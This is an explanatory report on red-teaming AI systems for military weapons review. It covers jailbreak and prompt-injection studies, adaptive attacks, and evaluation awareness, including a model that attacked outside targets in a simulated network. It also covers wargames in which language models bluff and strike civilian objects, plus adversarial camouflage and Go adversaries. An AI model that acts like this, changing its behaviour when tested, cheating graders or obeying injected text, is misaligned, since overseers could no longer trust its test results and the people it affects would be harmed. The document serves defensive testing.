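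| A robustness certificate | "On 49 per cent of test pictures, the label was right and no change smaller than 0.5 in L2 distance could alter it." | The recogniser withstands camouflage. |

Testers should not combine results from random trials and red-team attacks. If 2,995 random trials produce no failures and a red team succeeds in 10 of 50 attempts, the combined rate of 10 in 3,045 doesn't estimate the failure rate in ordinary use or under attack. The programme could also roughly halve that rate by running another 3,000 failure-free random trials.

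## Controlled attacks on frontier language models

AI companies publish detailed accounts of their red teaming, mostly of language models, the kind of software behind the headquarters summariser. The results show that a good score against known attacks is weak evidence that a model will withstand a determined attacker. They also show that the best-defended models have become much harder to break since 2024. A weapons reviewer can use both findings, but still has to check what each red team was looking for.

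### How companies red-team a model before release

A testing campaign begins with a threat model. For each area that OpenAI's testers examine, Ahmad and colleagues ask, "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" Company staff choose the first areas because they see the early results, and outside experts then narrow or widen the list. For the summariser, one answer might be that an enemy who controls an informant could cause a summary to leave out civilians, endangering families near a target.

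The company next decides what access to give testers. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a model that OpenAI released in September as its most capable yet. In the jailbreak tests, attackers faced the model without the classifiers that add protection in the finished product, so the scores measure only one layer of the defence. Outside testers may also have little time. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, had Astra for three days.

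A programming interface lets testers send thousands of inputs automatically, while the finished product shows them what an ordinary user would see. An army would need both, because the summariser's red team has to generate many false reports and check what reaches the officer's screen.

Human experts look for attacks that nobody has automated. According to VentureBeat, more than 400 outside testers spent over 5,000 hours, or roughly 12 hours each, on GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model. Under OpenAI's procedure, testers usually record each prompt and response, the kind of harm, how serious it is and why they think so. Anyone who reads about a working attack could reuse it, so a defence ministry would have to classify these notes but still let the legal reviewer see them.

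OpenAI also uses automated attackers such as GPT-Red, an AI agent that searches for ways past other models' defences. OpenAI uses its attacks to train new models as well as test them, so a model could learn to resist GPT-Red and little else. To check for this, OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker not used in training. The Pentagon's independent test data serves the same purpose. Other automated attackers hold a conversation with the model and adjust their approach after each answer. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts.

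AI models often grade the tests as well. An attacker can then succeed by fooling the grader, and the model being tested may also find a shortcut. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. Testers should therefore read at least a sample of the transcripts themselves.

After strengthening a model, OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that old weaknesses have not returned, then runs its newest automated attackers against the model. For DALL-E 3, staff gave the human testers' prompts to another model, which wrote many similar prompts for an automated test.

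Some testing continues between releases. AISI began red teaming OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, and OpenAI describes the work as an ongoing collaboration not tied to any one launch. A similar arrangement would suit the summariser, since its supplier may change the model at any time.

### Known attacks and adaptive attacks

The easiest way to test a defence is to run a fixed list of known attacks against it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) studied 12 published defences for language models to find out how reliable such results are. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

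Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that the model reads on someone else's behalf. The developers had tried four approaches: adding protective wording to the model's instructions, training the model on known attacks, placing a separate filter on its inputs or outputs, and running a check that the attacker was not supposed to know about.

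Nasr and colleagues chose the method they thought most likely to beat each defence. Most methods were automated searches, in which a program proposed an attack, scored the result, kept what worked and tried again. The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. Attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most defences.

Adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones. Two defences based on protective wording let through as few as 1 per cent of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95 per cent of adaptive ones. Against a model trained to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent. The most resistant filter still failed to stop 71 per cent of adaptive attacks.

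An automated search with no information about one of the hidden checks got past it 76 per cent of the time, while an attacker who knew exactly how the check worked succeeded 95 per cent of the time. Keeping its defences secret should therefore give an army some benefit, but not enough to rely on.

On a subset of the tasks, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. Hundreds of people competing for the best attack had an advantage over one program. The result therefore does not show that a typical person is better than the search, but it does suggest that a red team should include both.

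These percentages do not predict how often an enemy would deceive a summariser in operational use. The researchers allowed large computing budgets, and when testing filters they gave the search program the filter's confidence score after each attempt. An informant planting a report would rarely get such feedback. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not what resources that would take. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

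The experiment shows that a defence can score almost perfectly on a fixed list of known attacks and still fail completely against an attacker who studies the defence. If a supplier offers the army a summariser that blocked 99 per cent of known prompt injections, the reviewer should ask who tried to find new ones, and for how long.

### A public competition against AI agents

Nasr and colleagues mostly tested defences in isolation. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a much larger experiment with AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email and databases. Gray Swan AI, a company that develops red-teaming tools, ran a public competition in March and April 2025, with AISI among the sponsors. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated jobs for $171,800 in prizes. They tried to make the agents break their rules, for example by revealing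 another patient's medical records.

The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000, or about 3 per cent, succeeded. The success rate was 12.7 per cent by user session, in which a participant could try several times, and 100 per cent by type of forbidden behaviour, because every model broke every rule at least once. All three figures are correct, so a supplier who wanted to sell one of these models could quote the lowest.

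Participants who typed their attack directly to the agent succeeded in 5.7 per cent of sessions, while those who placed it in material that the agent would read, such as a log entry, succeeded in 27.1 per cent. When the aim was to make the agent take a forbidden action, the rates were 4.2 and 36.8 per cent. This is the most important result for the summariser, because an enemy whose messages the army intercepts can attack only through the material that the summariser reads.

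The organisers then picked 4,700 of the attacks and ran them against 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. With a single attempt, the attacks produced between 20 and 60 per cent of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the figure approached 100 per cent for most models.

Attacks that participants wrote for one model often worked on others, especially those from the same company. Attacks that beat the more robust models also tended to beat the weaker ones. An enemy could therefore practise on a commercial model related to the army's own. If several allied headquarters used models from the same family, one false message might mislead all of them.

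### Different red teams, different rankings

Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* that the ranking of models can depend on the red team that tests them. A ministry that chooses the model its red team broke less often might therefore choose differently with another red team. The researchers compared four chatbots by how easily each could be led into offensive statements about women. They used seven other language models as red teams, each of which wrote 1,000 questions.

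Of the four chatbots tested, Llama3-8B clearly offered the weakest protection overall against the seven red teams, but it offered the strongest when the red team was the model Mistral-7B. A tester could not have known from Mistral-7B itself that it was a poor choice. In another experiment, a model that looked better than its rival on single questions behaved worse in longer conversations.

Zollo and colleagues used small models that are now old and tested for bias, not security. Newer work on attacks that help users cause harm gives more stable rankings. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models in July 2026 for the research organisation FAR.AI. They built attacks from 67 techniques, most adapted from public sources. A program combined these at random to make 1,000 attacks, and experts guided the construction of another 500. They counted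 an attack as universal if it worked more than 75 per cent of the time in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

Against Grok 4.5, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, 63 of the 1,000 random attacks (about 6 per cent) were universal, compared with 385 of the 500 expert-guided attacks (77 per cent), which used the same set of techniques. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random attacks and 231 of the expert-guided ones were universal. The models ranked in the same order with both kinds of attack, and the experts mostly found more ways to exploit the same weak points.

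The rankings were probably stable because the random program and the experts drew on the same techniques. A team with different methods might have found other weaknesses. A ministry should therefore hire at least two teams that work independently of each other and collect their results separately. If the teams disagree about which model is safer, the ministry should treat the question as unresolved.

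### Has it become harder to break a model?

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, measures robustness by how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. AISI found one in every system it tested. But for two leading systems released six months apart, the time needed to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. An expert could break the earlier system using a publicly known weakness but needed a new attack for the later one. AISI links the improvement to better safety training, real-time monitoring and companies' efforts to find and fix weaknesses quickly.

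Progress continued in 2026. In the July tests by Timm and colleagues, none of the 1,500 attacks was universal against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In separate tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden hacking help that included a jailbreak, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Models also became harder to misdirect through material they read. Gray Swan ran 1,810 selected injections against both OpenAI models and estimated that the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts in a given scenario was 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 per cent for Astra.

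Anthropic's models have improved in the same way. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on the results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives an attack success rate of 0.1 per cent for single attempts on the benchmark that grew out of the 2025 competition, and a rate still close to zero after 100 attempts. Anthropic then reported that Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. In 2025, ten attempts were enough to make most models fail in almost every case, so this is a large change in little more than a year.

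Most of these results come from fixed sets of attacks, and the experiments by Nasr and colleagues give good reason to distrust such tests. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Adaptive attacks still succeeded in 2026. In February, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI's red team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

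OpenAI found that Astra resisted adaptive attackers quite different from those used in training better than earlier models did, which is stronger evidence than a high score on a fixed list of attacks. Its internal results show why one rate is never enough. In tests with GPT-Red, Astra withstood 99.79 per cent of injections. If each attempt had an independent 0.21 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be about 3 per cent, well below Gray Swan's 8.5 per cent. Neither figure is wrong, because the attacks and tasks were different, but a reviewer who saw only the internal one would be too optimistic.

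Safeguards that take an expert seven hours to break will stop many criminals. An intelligence service could assign a whole team for months. The improvement is real, but no published test shows that a model would withstand an effort on that scale.

Robustness also varies greatly between companies and subjects. Timm and colleagues estimated that finding a universal jailbreak by random search would cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Davies (2025), the head of AISI's red team, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. An update can improve robustness in one field only. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the newer version did no better in the other four fields.

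More capable models are not necessarily safer. In data from the 2025 competition, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness. AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. Companies have put much of that effort into preventing misuse for biological weapons and hacking, so an army cannot assume that the same model is equally hard to deceive about who lives in a village.

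An army might want an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, because it works on a closed network. According to Davies, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed models, largely because a user with the weights can remove the model's refusals with little effort. This weakness matters less for the summariser, since the enemy does not control the army's copy. But the enemy can download its own copy and practise attacks on it without anyone noticing.

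### Models that recognise a test

A test predicts a model's behaviour in service only if the model behaves the same way during the test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may lead it to act differently. An image recogniser that only labels pictures does not reason about whether it is being tested, but a frontier language model can. Frontier models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can search that text for signs of evaluation awareness.

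Signs that a model suspects it is being tested have become common. When Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra in situations that gave it an opportunity to deceive or sabotage, the model mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. At Astra's highest level of effort, the figure was 50.6 per cent. Astra rarely misbehaved, but Apollo concluded that this was not substantial evidence either way, because the model had often recognised the test and the testers had little time.

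A model's written reasoning does not reveal every case of evaluation awareness. Anthropic found significant rates of it in Claude Mythos 5 and noted that the model did not always put it into words. Anthropic also reported that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 verbalized this awareness significantly more often than earlier models. A reviewer should therefore treat the rate measured from written reasoning as a minimum.

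A model that recognises a test can look better or worse than it is, because it may behave well if it expects to be graded or carelessly if it believes that nothing is real. AISI encountered this problem when it gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated network. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs where the instructions did not mention internet access, for example by offering malicious code to a software project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

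Astra often considered whether the network was simulated, and AISI could not tell how far this influenced its actions. The result would be less alarming if the model attacked only because it had correctly identified the targets as fake. But AISI also pointed to earlier incidents in which other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting. An army would have a similar problem if the summariser treated a real warning about civilians as part of an exercise.

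Results differed thirtyfold between the two sets of instructions, so testers should use exactly the instructions that the summariser will have in service. Adding a single sentence can change the result more than switching to a new model does.

OpenAI has tried to make its tests harder to recognise. It replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff up to the last step, then had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol finish them with simulated tools. Another model compared Astra's version with the original and tried to pick the real one. It chose Astra's version 42.6 per cent of the time; 50 per cent would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra's reasoning still showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of the replays, against 0.76 per cent in the original work.

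Astra received 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol in these replays. When OpenAI excluded every case in which either model had shown awareness, the reduction was still about 57 per cent, so awareness the models put into words does not explain the improvement, though unspoken awareness might.

The army could copy this method by replaying archived intelligence reports, with a few planted ones among them, instead of using an invented village. The test report should state how often the model showed signs of recognising the test and give the results with and without those cases. OpenAI suggests treating tests in which a model reasons about its graders much like tests whose questions it saw during training. A weapons reviewer would therefore give less weight to a clean result from such a test but would still need an explanation for a failure.

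### Forbidden help and corrupted intelligence

Much of this work tests whether users can get help that the company wants the model to refuse. The results are of little use to a weapons reviewer assessing the summaries a model writes for an officer. A model trained to avoid the subject of weapons might even omit something important from those summaries. The army needs to know whether an enemy can corrupt the material the model reads or how the model judges that material.

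Prompt injection tests are closer to the military threat because the attacker is an outsider. However, an enemy can also mislead a model that summarises text without giving it any instructions.

| Attack | Who makes it | What the summariser receives | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | A request for forbidden help | The officer gets the help |
| Prompt injection | An outsider | A report that contains an instruction | The summary obeys the instruction |
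| False report | An outsider | A believable lie with no instruction | The summary presents the lie as fact |

Gray Swan's tests of Astra looked for harmful actions such as stealing or destroying data or making unauthorised payments. A low rate of successful injections is a good sign, but testers would have to measure the summariser's omissions separately.

Defences against prompt injection may do nothing about false reports. A model that accurately repeats an informant's lie has done what the officer asked, and there is no planted instruction for a filter to find. It would help if the summary named its sources and flagged any claim that only one of them supports. A red team could test this by adding a false report to a bundle whose contents are known and checking whether the summary repeats it without a warning.

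Filters can also block true reports. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections looked like ordinary messages, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked more harmless ones. In a headquarters, a harmless message might be a true report that a family has moved into the target building. The red team should therefore state how many genuine messages the defence discarded, as well as how many attacks it stopped.

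Summary quality is not a sufficient measure either. Zollo and colleagues had five language models summarise 250 invented résumés, each in four versions that differed only in a name and email address associated with a particular ethnic group. The summaries scored about equally well for every group on a standard measure of overlap with a reference text. But another model, acting as a hiring manager and reading Llama-2-7B's summaries, chose white candidates for interview about 5 per cent more often than Black or Hispanic ones.

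The hiring manager was simulated, so the size of the gap may differ with real people. The design would still suit the army. Testers could give real officers two summaries of the same village, one based on the original reports and one on a set altered by a red team, and compare how many officers approve the strike.

### Language models in simulated wars

Other researchers have studied how language models behave when they make military decisions themselves. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, published in 2025, Toby Drinkall ran 90 crisis simulations, set in three regions, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. The models chose targets over several turns. Drinkall counted how often they struck civilian and dual-use objects and estimated the civilian casualties they would accept.

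All three models attacked civilian objects, which the rule of distinction forbids. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 such attacks per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The average casualty value of the models' strikes rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a test that stopped after one or two decisions would have missed the worst behaviour.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied escalation by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The models bluffed about their intentions and tried to predict what the opponent believed. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance, and no model chose to give way completely.

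Both experiments are useful warnings against letting a general-purpose model decide on the use of force, but neither measures how often such a model would break the law in a real headquarters, where people would give it different instructions and check its advice. The models may also have treated the crises as games, and newer models might behave differently.

Each model in Payne's games faces an active opponent that responds to it and tries to mislead it, but only within the rules of the game. The opponent can lie about its intentions, but it cannot forge the intelligence that the model reads or try hundreds of messages to find one that distorts the model's judgement. Drinkall's simulations set models against one another in a developing conflict, but they do not include a red team that tampers with a model's information either.

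A test for the army could combine these methods with adversarial testing. Testers would run the same crisis scenario many times with accurate reports, then again with a red team allowed to plant a limited number of false reports and change them after seeing the results. They would count unlawful target choices in both sets of runs. The first count would show how often the model makes such choices without interference, and the difference between the counts would show how many more an enemy could cause.

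## Controlled attacks on target recognition and autonomous control

Researchers have attacked image recognisers for longer than they have attacked language models, and some recent experiments closely resemble the munition's task of finding vehicles from the air. Printed patterns can hide a vehicle from a recogniser outdoors, though far less reliably than on a screen. Experiments with game-playing programs show more generally that software can play better than any human and still lose almost every game to an opponent trained to exploit it.

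### Patterns, camouflage and decoys

A recogniser scores each label by combining many small visual cues, such as edges, colours and textures. People rely on partly different cues, so an attacker can search for a pattern that lowers the score for the right label or raises the score for a wrong one, while a person still sees a lorry with an odd picture on its roof. The attacker refines the pattern step by step, as when altering a single picture, but tests each version on many pictures of vehicles.

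A pattern for outdoor use has to work from many positions, so designers vary the angle, size and lighting of the pictures during the search. They also penalise colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The product may be a patch (a flat printed panel) or camouflage that covers a whole vehicle or a soldier's clothing. A decoy such as a plywood lorry needs none of this work, because it has the ordinary cues that the recogniser uses to identify a lorry. It may also fool people.

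The first well-known physical attacks took place at ground level. By 2019, researchers had used altered road signs to mislead image-recognition systems and a printed patch to hide a person from a detector. Such attacks are harder against aerial cameras, which capture the pattern from much further away and at changing angles.

### From the screen to the street

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, attacked a detector, a model that recognises objects and marks where they are. They had full access to the detector, an older model called YOLOv3 that they had retrained on overhead pictures of cars. In digital pictures, printed strips on the ground around a car cut the detector's confidence by 86 per cent on average, while a patch on the roof cut it by 73 per cent.

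They then printed the patterns and filmed three real cars, from about 40 metres above a street and from a drone about 60 metres above a car park. Over the street, a roof patch the size of a large poster reduced confidence to between 20 and 34 per cent of its level for a bare car. The strips had been the stronger attack on screen, but here they reduced confidence only to 43 per cent in one test and 75 per cent in another, so testers who chose an attack by its on-screen results would have taken the weaker one outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors make the strips less effective, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. Over the car park, the roof patch reduced confidence to between 21 and 75 per cent of the original level, depending on the car and the light.

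Part of the outdoor effect may have come from covering the roof, whatever the pattern. Woo and Lee compared patched cars only with bare ones outdoors, but they had also tried random patterns on screen. There, a random roof patch cut the detector's accuracy score from 56 to 20 per cent, and the designed patch cut it to 6 per cent.

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) compared designed roof decals with plain ones throughout. They designed the decals in a simulator, limited to the colours their printer could produce, the size of one flat panel, and the detail a camera can see from the air. Against four detectors, the designed decals hid 3 to 7 per cent of vehicles, and plain decals of the same size hid 1 to 5 per cent. Between half and nine-tenths of the apparent success therefore came from having any object on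 the roof. A test report that omits this comparison can greatly overstate how much an attack's design contributes.

The decals worked better against some models that outline vehicles pixel by pixel. With the camera pointing almost straight down, they made one such model miss 69 per cent of vehicles at heights of 19 to 30 metres but under 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres. They never worked when the camera was angled more than 60 degrees from vertical. If a munition searches from 60 metres and then dives, a pattern could have no effect during the search and a strong one just before impact, so testers need results for the whole approach.

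Shrestha and colleagues also printed a decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them at distances scaled to match the simulated heights. None of the 21 attacks within the simulated range worked. By the same arithmetic that testers use for failure-free trials, this rules out only success rates above 13.3 per cent. The simulator had predicted 12.1 per cent, so the physical test was too small to show whether it was wrong. Among the older studies in their review, one found that patches also worked on real cars, while another concluded that real attacks on overhead detectors were much harder than earlier work had suggested.

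Camouflage over the whole vehicle may be more effective than a patch. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 66 to 73 per cent for such camouflage against three families of recogniser, using a 1:18 scale model photographed from various angles and distances. Those rates were lower than in simulation, and the scale model did not reproduce the dust and vibration of a real vehicle.

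Photographs of spectacular failures can exaggerate the threat, because the attack may have been designed for a single image. Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate pattern for each of 24 pictures, with no printing limits. Every attack succeeded, and the model lost 47 per cent of the vehicle's pixels outside the area the pattern covered. When a single pattern had to work on every vehicle, the model lost under 7 per cent of those pixels. The lower figure is the relevant one, because an enemy cannot change the pattern on a vehicle's roof for each frame of the munition's video.

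### Superhuman programs with a blind spot

The clearest evidence that excellent average performance does not protect software from an opponent comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory with black and white stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself and was far better than the best human players.

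The researchers trained an adversary program by having it play a fixed copy of KataGo and learn from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network to evaluate any position but could not read the network's parameters. The first adversary learned to make KataGo end games too early. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule and trained another adversary with about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The second adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

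The adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, which the adversary then captures. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring. More computation helped a little, but KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games when it examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home equipment.

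Players had used KataGo since 2019, and apparently no one had exploited this weakness. An army could likewise fly its munition for years without a serious mistake and learn little about what a deliberate search for weaknesses would find.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first trained KataGo on examples of the trap. The second ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. The third replaced the program's neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently.

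| Defence | Games lost to earlier attackers | Games lost to a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the trap | None | 92 per cent |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 81 per cent |
| A different type of network | 2.5 per cent | 78 per cent |

The defences had some value. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games against the second defence won only 4 per cent when the defender could look much further ahead, although a different attacker still won 42 per cent when the defender looked even further. Tseng and colleagues also found that stopping any one fixed attack took few resources. Success against known attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety even in a game with exact rules and few possible moves, as it was for language models.

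Nobody appears to have published a Go program since then that withstands newly trained attackers. Later work in other settings fits this pattern. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), a program removed some of a card player's legal moves, and it did 4.8 times as much damage when it had learned which moves to remove as when moves were removed at random. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested 432 versions of an attacker against six defended programs that control simulated robots. The most damaging versions differed from one defence to the next, so an army that changes its munition's defences needs its red team to retune its attacks.

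The 97 per cent win rate against KataGo does not predict how often similar attacks would succeed against weapons. The adversary trained against a fixed copy of KataGo, and its moves always reached the board exactly as intended. An enemy soldier with a painted panel has neither advantage, though the enemy could practise on the target recogniser if it obtained a copy.

### How much the enemy has to know

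The main objection to laboratory attacks is that the attacker knows too much about the system. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, accepts much of this criticism. Its *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) points out that most laboratory demonstrations gave researchers complete control over the data and access to the AI's inner workings. The results may not carry over to military operations. Woo and Lee had full access to their detector, and Shrestha and colleagues designed their decals with full access to two models.

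An enemy without access to the munition's recogniser can design a pattern against a similar model and hope that it transfers. The evidence that this works is mixed. Shrestha and colleagues built a decal against one model and found that it beat a plain decal by 15 percentage points on that model, but by only 3 points on a closely related one. The vehicle camouflage in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* did better because its designers optimised it against several models. An enemy who does not know which recogniser the munition carries could do the same.

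Go offers a more worrying example, because people can learn an attack on one program and use it against others. Without retraining, Wang and colleagues' adversary won only 6.1 per cent of games against the program Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. But one of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned its strategy by studying its games and won more than 90 per cent of games against a KataGo bot run by someone else. Other players then used the strategy to beat several more programs, including one whose code is secret. An attacker with access to one system may therefore find a weakness that can be exploited in others without such access.

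Captured equipment could provide that access. An enemy who gets the recogniser from a recovered munition running can test patterns on it, much as the Go adversary practised on KataGo. Armies already study captured drones. In 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service published details of the commercial computer inside a Russian drone that uses AI to find targets. There seems to be no public case of an army extracting a recogniser from a captured weapon and designing camouflage against it. Encryption might prevent the extraction, so the threat model should state whether testers assume that the enemy has a working copy.

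Simple deception requires neither access to the system nor machine learning. US Marines once got past a person detector by hiding under a cardboard box, and Ukrainian officials told *The Washington Post* in 2022 that wooden copies of rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Lack of access is a strong objection to attacks that change individual pixels and a fairly strong one to finely tuned patches, but it hardly applies to boxes, nets and plywood. A red team that tries only sophisticated attacks would miss the ones an enemy is most likely to use first.

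An attack may also fail because of the attacker's limits. Shrestha and colleagues' first attack on one model succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time, barely more often than a plain decal, which could have suggested that the model's design made it immune. They then found a fault in their search, and correcting it raised the success rate to 5.9 per cent. When a red team fails, reviewers should therefore ask for evidence that its methods work on another model.

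### Extra sensors and human checks

An infrared camera detects heat, so printed colours that fool an ordinary camera may not affect it. If two separate tricks each fool one of the cameras 70 per cent of the time, and the failures are independent, together they fool both cameras 49 per cent of the time. A single object that works against both cameras can remove that independence. In 2023 Xingxing Wei and colleagues made a patch from heat-insulating material that hid people from both kinds of camera in roughly 70 per cent of attempts. Extra sensors make attacks harder, but testers have to attack the sensors together to find out how much harder.

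The benefit also depends on how the software combines the sensors. If the munition attacks only when both cameras identify a military vehicle, an enemy must fool both to make it strike a bus, but only one to hide a military lorry. Civilians are therefore safer. If either camera can trigger an attack, the effects are reversed. For a weapons reviewer, the first arrangement is clearly better, even though the munition may fail to attack some military targets.

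Human checks also catch some attacks and miss others. Many printed patterns look strange, and an operator who sees a brightly coloured mosaic on a roof may become suspicious. In Go, even novices can learn to avoid the trap that defeats superhuman programs. *VFACamou* (2026) describes wearable anti-drone camouflage designed to blend into its surroundings, because people easily spot conspicuous patterns. The camouflage lowered the detection rates of eight detectors. People also fall for good decoys, and they are less likely to notice a disguise in a small, shaky picture in the few seconds before a strike.

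If the army added a human check to the munition, testers would have to show operators the same kind of video they would see in combat, for the same length of time. Clear photographs would make the check look more effective than it is.

### DARPA's research programmes

DARPA has run two programmes on these problems. It announced one of them, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), in 2019. GARD aimed to explain why learned models are vulnerable, develop defences against broad classes of attack, and build better ways to test them. Its public tools included Armory, software for running attacks against defences under repeatable conditions, and a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in real places. Researchers could use these tools to compare defences fairly, but not to determine how a complete weapon behaves in the field.

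The newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), focuses on attack. DARPA's *SABER* page states that nobody has practically demonstrated adversarial attacks on AI in operational settings, so the security risks of AI on the battlefield remain "largely unknown". The programme aims to build a red team to assess ground vehicles and drones that the military could field within one to three years.

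SABER's programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, wants red teams to attack the whole chain of equipment and software. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he complains that earlier work has been "overly focused on the model". An enemy could also alter the surroundings, interfere with a sensor or corrupt the training data. SABER's red team can combine printed patterns with hacking and electronic warfare, as long as the attack affects the AI.

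The plan has two exercises of nine months each. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, explains that in the first, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second, it tries to make a drone fail its reconnaissance or strike mission. The programme scores the red team with the formula

R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

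where P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack on a common scale, and the three θ values are weights that add up to one. If a vehicle normally averages 20 kilometres per hour and an attack slows it to 8, P is 0.4. A higher R means a more effective red team, and the programme wants R to rise by 20 per cent over the baseline by the third experiment in each exercise.

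Counting time and cost is useful because an attack that takes a laboratory six months is less of a threat than one that takes a platoon an afternoon. But very different attacks can get the same score. With equal weights, an attack with P at 0.4 and T and C both at 0.5 gets the same R as one with P at 0.8 and T and C both at 0.3, although the first cuts the vehicle's speed by 60 per cent and the second by only 20. A reviewer would therefore need the three figures separately.

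SABER's rules address the objection about access. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will work with four levels of knowledge, from full access to almost none. It must also consider several sensors at once, and testers will record the computing power it uses. The army could guard its software against an attack that works only with full access, but if the attack works without access, the army has to change the system or restrict its use.

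The programme does not cover language models, so it will not help with the summariser. It also does not develop defences, though the red team will share its findings with the teams that own the systems.

As of early December 2026, DARPA does not appear to have published any results from the exercises. The public record consists mostly of plans, rules and contracts, including a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems reported in February in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). The lack of published results is little evidence of how well the attacks work, because participants need security clearances and DARPA must approve any publication. The results may eventually reach reviewers inside the Pentagon but not allied governments or the public.

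### Hidden lorries and mistaken buses

Most of the aerial experiments measure whether a pattern can hide a vehicle, but the principle of distinction mainly concerns whether the munition mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one. A pattern that hides a lorry from the recogniser does not show that another pattern could make it classify a bus as a lorry. The turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle shows that such errors are possible, but not how often an enemy could cause them when the object is seen from 60 metres up.

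Hiding a target can still endanger civilians indirectly. If camouflage causes the munition to miss a lorry, the munition may keep searching and dive on the next vehicle that scores high enough, which could be civilian. Testers should therefore record what the munition does after it loses a target.

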